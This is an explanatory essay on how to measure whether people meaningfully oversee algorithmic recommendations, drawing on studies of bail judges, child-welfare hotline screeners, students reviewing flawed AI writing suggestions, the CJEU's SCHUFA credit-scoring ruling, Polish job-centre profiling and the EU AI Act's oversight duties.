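A judge who often overrides a tool contributes to the decisions, but that contribution could be knowledge or error. One could compare the judge's results with those the tool would have achieved alone, but courts observe misconduct only among people who are released. If the judge detained someone the tool would have released, nobody knows how that person would have behaved.

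*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) solves this problem with data from a large mid-Atlantic city that assigns cases to judges roughly at random. The paper compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge doesn't look worse just for being more lenient.

Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those released miss court or commit a new offense. At the same release rate, the algorithm would have released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. This judge detained some of them, but other judges saw similar people and released more of them. Suppose that within this low-score group, judges who release 80% of people see misconduct in 13% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 14%. Extending the line to an imaginary judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 15% for the algorithm,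 three points lower than the first judge's rate.

By this method, Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The good and bad judges had similar override rates, and both groups overrode the algorithm for defendants with similar scores and records. A court would therefore learn almost nothing about which judges were best or worst from how often they overrode the algorithm.

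The more accurate and less accurate judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. They also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offense while on release. In a survey, the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges put more on mental health, drug use and financial resources. The more accurate judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

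The estimate depends on extending the line correctly, although other methods gave similar results. It also assumes that judges should care only about misconduct. This is more reasonable for bail than for sentencing, because the law in this city doesn't allow judges to consider anything else when they decide bail.

The 90% figure doesn't measure the tool's influence. Its baseline is the algorithm deciding alone, whereas unaided agreement describes the judge deciding alone. All of these judges had the algorithm's recommendation, so the comparison can't show how they would have decided without it. There is some evidence that the recommendation influenced their decisions, since release rates fell sharply at the score where it switched from release to detention.

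In Dane County, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that replacing the commissioner with the tool would make decisions less accurate. One reason is that the tool was harsher. In the cases where commissioners had no printout, it would have recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while they imposed it 25% of the time. Many of the tool's errors were cases where it recommended cash bail for people who would have behaved well without it. Angelova and colleagues' method removes this kind of difference by holding the release rate fixed. The tools may also have differed in quality, since Danser and colleagues suspect that the one in Dane County was not very good at predicting risk. Whether a high override rate is sensible or harmful could therefore depend on the tool.

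### Repeated exposure

The Dane County trial uses decisions made without the printout to measure what commissioners would do on their own. But the same commissioners also decided cases with the printout, often on the same day. After seeing hundreds of recommendations, a commissioner might learn to roughly predict them and apply the same reasoning when the printout was missing.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, mostly in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with changes of this kind. They propose four effects that a trial should distinguish. They define them for outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, but the same comparisons work for agreement with a tool. Suppose that, after a year, four groups of commissioners agree with a tool's recommendation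 at these invented rates:

| Experience with the tool | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Has never seen it | 70% |
| Sees it today for the first time | 78% |
| Has seen it in every case, including today's | 85% |
| Has seen it in every case until today | 76% |

The immediate effect, the difference between seeing the tool for the first time and never seeing it, is 8 points. Habituation, the further change that comes with long use, adds 7 points. The global effect, the difference between always having the tool and never having it, is therefore 15 points.

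The fourth is the skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. Here it is 6 points. Wang and Baiocchi include it mainly to find out whether people lose skills when they rely on algorithms, but it also tests whether unaided judgment is a stable baseline. If the effect is zero, a commissioner who has used the tool for a year and then goes without it for a day is a good substitute for one who has never seen it.

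If the tool still influences commissioners when its recommendation is hidden, hiding it in random cases gives a misleading estimate of the tool's effect. Once commissioners are used to the tool, such a trial would compare 85% agreement when the recommendation is shown with 76% when it is hidden. The measured effect would be 9 points instead of 15, because it would leave out the six points of influence that persist. The trial could also overstate the effect if commissioners who had grown tired of the tool deliberately disagreed with what they expected it to recommend, making unaided agreement too low.

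Imai and colleagues tested whether seeing the printout in earlier cases affected later decisions in Dane County and found no evidence that it did. This is some reassurance about the 5.6-point figure, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

Wang and Baiocchi's solution is to randomize decision-makers instead of cases. Some always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. This design requires many decision-makers. Even a basic version needs two for each period of the trial, so a year of monthly changes would take at least 24, which is more than many courts have.

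Long use can also weaken a tool's influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Stevenson and Doleac's study of Virginia, where judges began using a risk assessment in sentencing in 2003. The tool's recommendations affected sentences less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see this as a reason to worry less about automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much. However, the study covers only one tool in one state, and they say more long-term studies are needed.

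Dane County can no longer study this with its original design. In January 2020, the court was to begin printing the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody, according to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The county can still count how often commissioners override the assessment. But unless it hides the assessment in some cases again, its only comparison will be how often commissioners in the trial agreed with the assessment without seeing it. As those commissioners retire and are replaced by others who have always had the printout, that rate will become a less reliable guide to what current commissioners would decide on their own.

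## Child-welfare screening and writing suggestions: how people respond to wrong outputs

A court rarely finds out whether a tool's advice to detain someone was wrong. When researchers know which of a system's outputs are wrong, they can compare how often people reject the wrong outputs and the correct ones. If the two rates are equal, people are not distinguishing wrong outputs from correct ones, however often they override the system overall.

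Suppose Dora and Emil each review 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Both override 10% of the 1,000, but Dora picks hers at random, while Emil mostly overrides wrong ones.

| | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 10 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Sound recommendations overridden | 90 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 180 | 40 |

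Overriding a recommendation corrects a mistake if the recommendation was wrong and creates one if it was right. Emil therefore reduces mistakes from 100 to 40, while Dora raises them to 180. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. Their decisions could be right anywhere from 33.3% to 100% of the time, depending on which recommendations they reject.

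*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as being able to tell good advice from bad and acting on the difference. A screener who does this may still be influenced by the system. The same results could come from studying each recommendation closely or from ignoring them all and judging the cases well.

Accepting a wrong output doesn't prove influence either, because people make some of the same mistakes on their own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports an experiment in which an AI suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but only some physicians saw them. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for physicians who didn't see it. The difference was not statistically significant, so most of the agreement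 with the AI's errors might have occurred anyway. As with bail recommendations, measuring the influence requires knowing how often people would agree with the AI without seeing its output.

### A fault at a child welfare hotline

Workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate, or "screen in". In August 2016, the county gave them a risk assessment tool that uses records such as a family's past contact with child welfare services and the courts. One of its models predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and another predicts whether someone will call about the child again. The tool shows the highest score, from 1 to 20, that either model gives any child in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool also shows a "mandatory screen-in" flag, and the worker can decline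 to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

A fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so the tool could treat a family with a long history as having none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown. The study covered decisions from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls the county had to investigate by law. A "correct" score here is what the model would have calculated from the right data, and it could still be a poor prediction.

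The researchers first checked whether the tool had changed decisions. Workers screened in about 45% of cases both before and after the county introduced it, probably because the county investigates as many cases as its staff can handle. But among cases whose correct score warranted a mandatory flag, the screen-in rate rose from 58% to 71%.

They then compared cases with similar displayed scores. Among those displayed as 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of the cases whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. If workers had followed the tool blindly, these rates would have been about the same. Workers also screened in 66% of all cases with a mandatory flag, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

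The result for wrong flags is much less certain. In a later paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova counted only 41 wrong flags, so a nine-point difference could easily be due to chance. By contrast, scores were too low in about 53% of the paper's 10,946 cases, although many were off by only a few points.

### What else the workers could see

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) write in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the workers did not know about the fault. They could therefore correct for a wrong score without realizing that the tool had miscalculated it. A worker who saw a score of 12 and a long list of earlier reports might have given more weight to the reports.

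The workers had plenty of information besides the score. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family in a database that still contained the correct records. A call and its paperwork took 25 to 35 minutes on average, and the score appeared only after the worker had entered the details. Many workers had also done the job before the tool existed.

The tool displayed a score without explaining it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing the inputs might have helped workers find the fault, but might also have discouraged them from checking the original records.

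### Whether the fault was as good as random

The 60% and 30% come from cases with similar displayed scores but different correct scores, so they show whether workers could tell those cases apart. Measuring the displayed score's influence requires comparing cases with the same correct score but different displayed scores. If the fault had affected cases at random, that comparison would have been as good as an experiment.

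The errors were not random. A false zero changes the score only if the true number was not zero, so families with no history were less exposed. Fogliato and colleagues could predict the size of the error from other facts about a case much more accurately than by guessing.

Among cases with the same correct score, workers were more likely to screen in those whose displayed score was too low. These cases were probably riskier in ways that even the correct score missed, since it's hard to see how a low score could have made workers more likely to screen them in. After an investigation, the county was also more likely to offer these families services or reopen an earlier case.

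The low scores may still have influenced workers. Suppose workers would have screened in 80% of these riskier cases after seeing the correct score, but screened in only 70% because the displayed score was too low. If they screened in 60% of the cases with correct scores, comparing 70% with 60% would not reveal the ten-point effect of the low scores. The same problem affects De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that workers screened in the highest-risk cases at about the same rate whatever score they saw.

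There were also signs that workers followed some wrong flags. Fogliato and colleagues found that workers screened in wrongly flagged cases more often than similar cases without a flag, and that these investigations less often led to services. With only 41 cases, this is weak evidence of automation bias. It is consistent with the earlier 57%, because workers may have followed some wrong flags while still resisting them more than correct ones.

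The tool may also have influenced cases where its display was wrong. About two thirds of the cases that should have had a mandatory flag didn't show one, yet workers screened in more of this group after the tool's introduction than before. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of these cases still had fairly high scores, and suggest that using the tool may have led workers to pay more attention to family history in general. If so, rejecting a particular score would not make a worker's decision independent of the tool.

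### Senior and junior screeners

Cheng and Chouldechova used data up to the end of 2019 to examine whether experience affected how closely screeners followed the tool. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked at the hotline before the tool arrived, with 16 junior screeners who started afterwards and 49 temporary screeners. After adjusting for the recorded features of the case, each extra point on the displayed score made senior screeners about 0.8 percentage points more likely to screen in a case, and junior screeners about 1.1 points. This small gap suggests that screeners who had never done the job without the tool followed it slightly more closely.

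However, senior and junior screeners were about equally good at compensating for wrong scores. Among cases with no mandatory flag, senior screeners were 14 points more likely to screen in a case if its displayed score was too low than if the same displayed score was correct. For junior screeners, the difference was 15 points.

When the score was too high, screeners of all kinds treated the case much like one with a correct score. They may have preferred an unnecessary investigation to a missed case of abuse, or they may have found these errors harder to spot. A worker who sees a low score and a long record has a specific reason to disagree with the tool, but a score that is too high may not contradict the record so obviously.

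*Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience mattered more. Radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% and 45.5% of the time. These gaps include the benefit of correct suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate the harm.

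### Students and eight suggestions

Deliberately showing hotline workers wrong scores would be unethical, but researchers can plant errors more easily when little is at stake. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) did so in *Think Before You Accept*, a study in a data science course at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal, and the language model GPT-4.1 then gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it.

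Four suggestions were sound and four had deliberate flaws:

- a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references
- an irrelevant source of data
- an illogical interpretation of possible results
- a structure unsuited to a proposal, with the hypothesis after a long background section

The researchers checked 152 of the suggestions, and all but five were as intended. Every student saw a note that AI content can include mistakes.

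In the main comparison, the researchers randomly assigned 129 students to two groups. Both groups accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, but one group also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

| | No reasons required | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Difference, in points | 16 | 45 |
| Overall override rate | 27% | about 37% |
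| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who didn't have to give reasons could partly distinguish sound suggestions from flawed ones, but still accepted nearly two thirds of the flawed ones. Requiring reasons lowered acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points. Acceptance of sound suggestions rose by five points, which could be due to chance.

A third group could accept all eight suggestions at once, as many commercial writing tools allow, and 32% did. This is almost the same as the 31% among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately. Tao and colleagues conclude that extra clicks alone don't make people think harder.

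The override rate rose in this experiment because half of the suggestions were flawed. If only one in twenty had been flawed, and students had accepted sound and flawed suggestions at the same rates, the override rate would have been about 20% without reasons and 16% with them. A company that introduced the requirement might therefore see fewer overrides and conclude that its staff had become more compliant, even though they had become better at catching errors.

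The students had to explain accepting a suggestion as well as rejecting one, so accepting no longer saved them any writing. A requirement to explain only disagreement, like the one for Kentucky's judges, could have quite a different effect because it makes agreeing easier.

### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

Many of the students' reasons were superficial. Some accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable", and some repeated the same few words for several suggestions. Among students who rejected the made-up theory, 24 objected that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them raised no other objection. Only 14 questioned whether the theory was true. The others might well have accepted a made-up theory that supported their argument.

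The experiment can't show exactly why the requirement worked. Writing reasons takes time, and the median time spent on the decisions rose from about two minutes to five among students who did not accept everything. Being asked for a reason may also make students suspect that something is wrong, although general suspicion should have reduced acceptance of the sound suggestions as well. Tao and colleagues propose a comparison group that spends the same time writing something unrelated to the quality of the suggestions. They did not measure whether the final proposals were better.

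Other studies show that people can recognize an error and still not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and could then change their own. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and only 10% of the correct outputs. Yet they revised their own ratings at nearly the same rate, 21% after seeing an error and 17% after seeing a correct output. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar pattern among trainee doctors reading breast images. In 19.4% of the cases where they classified the image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. A test should therefore record people's final decisions as well as whether they notice a problem.

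### Planted errors and everyday ones

People may catch planted errors more easily than real ones. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 55% of the largest planted errors but only 29% of the smallest, so the catch rate depends heavily on how obvious the researchers make the errors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that AI systems for reviewing scientific papers did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions inserted by a language model. Human reviewers might have the same difficulty. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked an AI agent's programming work and were often highly confident even when they missed defects that caused no visible failure.

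Errors are also much rarer in ordinary work than in most tests. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Cancer, for example, might be present in only 0.5% of breast screening images. Students who rejected 59% of flawed suggestions when half of all suggestions were flawed might reject a smaller share if only one in a hundred were.

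People who expect errors also behave differently. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants warned that the AI could be wrong later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those not warned.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing people during their normal work. An organization would secretly alter some of an AI system's advice to see whether staff reject it, much as companies send employees fake scam emails. Unannounced drills are more realistic, but a wrong diagnosis that nobody catches could harm a patient. Hunter and colleagues would therefore let doctors suspend the drills in an emergency. For something like the control of nuclear weapons, they would run drills only during training.

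They also warn that staff might overcorrect and reject good advice. To detect this, an organization would also have to record how often people reject sound outputs, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

### Errors that leave no trace

All of these tests begin with an output that someone can accept or reject. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer can check whether a citation in an AI-written draft is real, but the draft won't show that an important precedent is missing. The lawyer can find that out only by repeating the research.

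The same is true of an option set. A student could have rejected all four flawed suggestions, accepted all four sound ones, and still handed in a proposal whose worst problem the AI never mentioned. That student would do very well on a test with planted errors, even though the system had chosen every suggestion they considered. Measuring that influence requires changing the option set.

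## The SCHUFA ruling: when a score counts as the decision

European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, so a company might avoid this by putting an employee at the end of an automated process. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on a case in which one company calculated a credit score and another refused a loan.

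The applicant, whom the court calls OQ, was refused the loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German agency that predicts whether people will repay their debts. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete some that she said was wrong. According to the CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

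### How the court reached its answer

The ruling interprets Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The version the court interpreted generally protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" with legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorizes with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the ruling was the first time the court had interpreted the article.

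The CJEU held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The remaining question was whether the score affected people significantly, and the court relied on the premise that lenders draw "strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse loan applicants with an insufficient score in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that a score with such a "determining role" is itself a decision under Article 22.

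The bank employee's involvement therefore matters only as evidence of how much the bank relies on the score. If employees sign every refusal but nearly always follow the score, their signatures don't take the score outside Article 22.

The court was worried about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the bank's refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, because it would merely have prepared the decision. The bank generally couldn't provide it either, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

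The ruling did not ban credit scoring. The court left it to the Wiesbaden judges to assess whether German law contains a valid exception (CJEU press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). The judges had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

The reasoning could also apply outside banking. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that on the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies to AI systems that prepare decisions. A ranking of job applicants might count as a decision if recruiters almost always reject those at the bottom.

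### Evidence that a bank "draws strongly" on a score

The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding about refusals and did not set a threshold or a method for measuring the score's influence. A judge could look at how often a bank refuses people with low scores, how often it overrides the score, or what happens when the score changes, and these measures can give quite different answers.

Suppose three banks each receive 1,000 applications, 200 of them from people who score below the bank's cutoff. The last two rows of the table show what would happen to those same 200 people if the bank couldn't see their scores, or if it saw scores above the cutoff instead.

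| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring applicants refused | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| Override rate across all applications | 5% | 25% | 10% |
| Low-scoring applicants refused if the score were hidden | 93% | 35% | 10% |
| Low-scoring applicants refused if the score were above the cutoff | 10% | 30% | 5% |

The override rate counts loans to people with low scores and refusals of people with high ones. Bank B has the highest rate because it also refuses 30% of high-scoring applicants, perhaps for lacking a steady job. Those 240 refusals and its ten loans to people with low scores make 250 overrides.

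A and B appear to rely on the score equally because they refuse the same share of low-scoring applicants, and B appears to rely on it least because its employees override it most often. But hiding the score would reduce refusals of low-scoring applicants by 60 percentage points at B, 50 at C and only 2 at A, where employees would check the bank's own records and turn down nearly the same people.

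However, Bank A's employees don't check those records when they have a score. If the agency gave the same applicants high scores, refusals would fall by 85 points, more than at either of the other banks. The score's causal effect at Bank A is therefore tiny compared with having no score, but very large compared with having a high score. A bank deciding whether to keep paying for scores needs the first comparison, while the second is more relevant to someone like OQ, who believes the agency has the wrong data about her.

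The refusal rate for low scores is closest to the finding the CJEU relied on. At least half of Bank C's low-scoring applicants lose a loan they would have received if the bank hadn't seen their score. But a judge who used only the refusal rate might decide that Bank C does not draw strongly on the score, since 60% is far from "almost all cases".

A bank can calculate the first two rows from its records, but the others require an experiment or a natural experiment. It could hide the score in randomly chosen cases, though it might not want to lend that way. It could also compare people just above and below the cutoff, as Albright did with bail recommendations in Kentucky, but this would show the effect only for people near the cutoff.

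Another problem for the credit agency is that its customers hold the records of who got a loan. The press release describes the score as an automated decision "in so far as" those customers give it a determining role. Under that wording, the same score could be a decision when the agency sends it to one bank but not when it sends it to another.

### Unemployed people in Poland

Polish job centres show how hard it is to interpret such figures. From 2014 to 2019, they used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could receive. The system used a simple points formula, not machine learning.

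Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe how the software worked. It took the answers to eight questions, on matters such as age and education, from existing records. A counsellor interviewed the person and entered answers to sixteen more. The software then calculated a profile, which the counsellor could change. About a third of people were assigned the third profile and lost access to most job programmes. Nobody could appeal against their profile.

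Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska take this figure from a 2015 letter from the labour ministry to job centre directors. In a later count, the rate was below 4%, so the commonly cited figure may not hold for the whole period the system was in use, but changes were rare either way.

The ministry also reported that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. The two figures are compatible. If every counsellor had profiled 1,000 people, the average would be about six changes each, or twelve among those who had ever made one. The same data could be used to defend the system, because half the staff had used their power to correct it, or to criticise it, because the computer's answer stood more than 99% of the time.

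The computer's profile seems to have been decisive by the standard of "almost all cases". But as with judges, a low override rate doesn't show what the counsellors would have decided without the computer, or that they approved of the system. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, reports a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, in which 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct assistance better and almost 88% considered the forms of help allowed for each profile inappropriate.

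Overriding the computer also took effort. Counsellors had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. They had little time for this, since the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer.

### Influence through the answers

The counsellors could also affect the profile before the software calculated it. They decided how to explain the questions, and sometimes skipped one if they thought they knew the answer. They also had to fit people's answers into a fixed list that the unemployed person could not see. One question listed 22 obstacles to finding work, but not homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, a counsellor might tick "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Some counsellors made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile,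 whatever their automated score.

*Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, describes similar differences among staff at the offices. Many treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) describe such practices as working around the system "without overtly correcting it".

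A counsellor could decide that someone belongs in the second profile and pick answers that produce it. The records would then show that the counsellor accepted the computer's recommendation, even though that recommendation only reproduced the counsellor's own decision. There could therefore be a good deal of human influence behind the 0.58%, as well as a good deal of deference.

Unemployed people could influence the result too. Flaszyńska writes that the questionnaire eventually circulated online, and that some people deliberately gave answers that would put them in the third profile. They had registered to keep benefits such as health insurance and wanted the job centre to leave them alone.

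If people were choosing answers to reach a particular profile, unusually many scores should have fallen just past the boundary, and the ministry could have checked for this. Such clustering would also have made a comparison of people on either side of the boundary unreliable, because the two groups would no longer have been alike.

Even a perfect measure of who determined people's profiles would not show who determined the help they got. People in the second profile could apply for a programme, but there wasn't enough money for everyone. Job centres received bonuses for getting people into work, and one manager described choosing the most promising candidates as "picking raisins". Moving someone from the third profile to the second might therefore have changed their options but not the help they received.

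Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that some of the profiling rules were unconstitutional, and the government abolished the system in June 2019. The tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, specified which personal data the system could process. The ruling did not settle how much the computer had determined.

### People who are necessary and people who can correct

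Baum and Laux make a distinction that helps explain what the Polish figure leaves out. They call a person "constitutive" if the process can't produce a decision without them, like the manager whose click every order needs. A person is "corrective" if the process produces a decision by default but they can prevent or change it. For example, a bank employee is constitutive if the software waits for them to approve each refusal. If it instead sends the refusal after ten minutes unless they object, the employee is corrective, even if they see the same information in both cases.

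The Polish counsellors had both a necessary and a corrective role. They entered the answers the software needed to calculate a profile, and they could change the profile afterwards. The 0.58% measures only how often they changed it.

Baum and Laux point out that a person's role also depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. An employee who must sign the refusal is necessary to the bank's loan decision, but calculating the score may involve no human at all. The CJEU considered the score separately, so SCHUFA could not rely on the bank's involvement.

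According to Baum and Laux, many people read Article 22 as requiring a necessary human step. A compulsory signature meets that requirement even when the person signs everything, so the person can have formal authority without real authority. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European guidelines under which an organization cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The involvement must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture", although the consultation adds that nobody has fully defined what makes involvement meaningful.

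### The duty in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a separate rule on human oversight, which Baum and Laux regard as mainly corrective. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Bauer (2026) summarizes it in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, overseers must know what the system can't do, read its output correctly, guard against automation bias, and be able to reject an output or shut the system down. Article 26 requires organizations using such a system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

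These duties cover uses such as hiring and assessing creditworthiness, but they do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for these uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, stresses that Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to override the system, not just be present. A regulator can easily check that a company has appointed and trained an overseer, but it is harder to check whether that person would recognize and reject a bad output. The override rate is weak evidence of this ability, because someone supervising an accurate system may have little to correct. Planted errors, like the flawed suggestions in Tao and colleagues' experiment, would test it more directly.

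Oversight can also happen before the system handles any applications. Baum and Laux call oversight "anticipatory" when a person sets limits in advance and can revise them after seeing how the system behaves. A manager who chooses a bank's cutoff has this kind of control. Suppose Bank B's manager lowers the cutoff so that 100 of the 200 low-scoring applicants now pass, and employees treat them as if their scores had risen. The bank would make about 65 more loans without any employee overriding a score.
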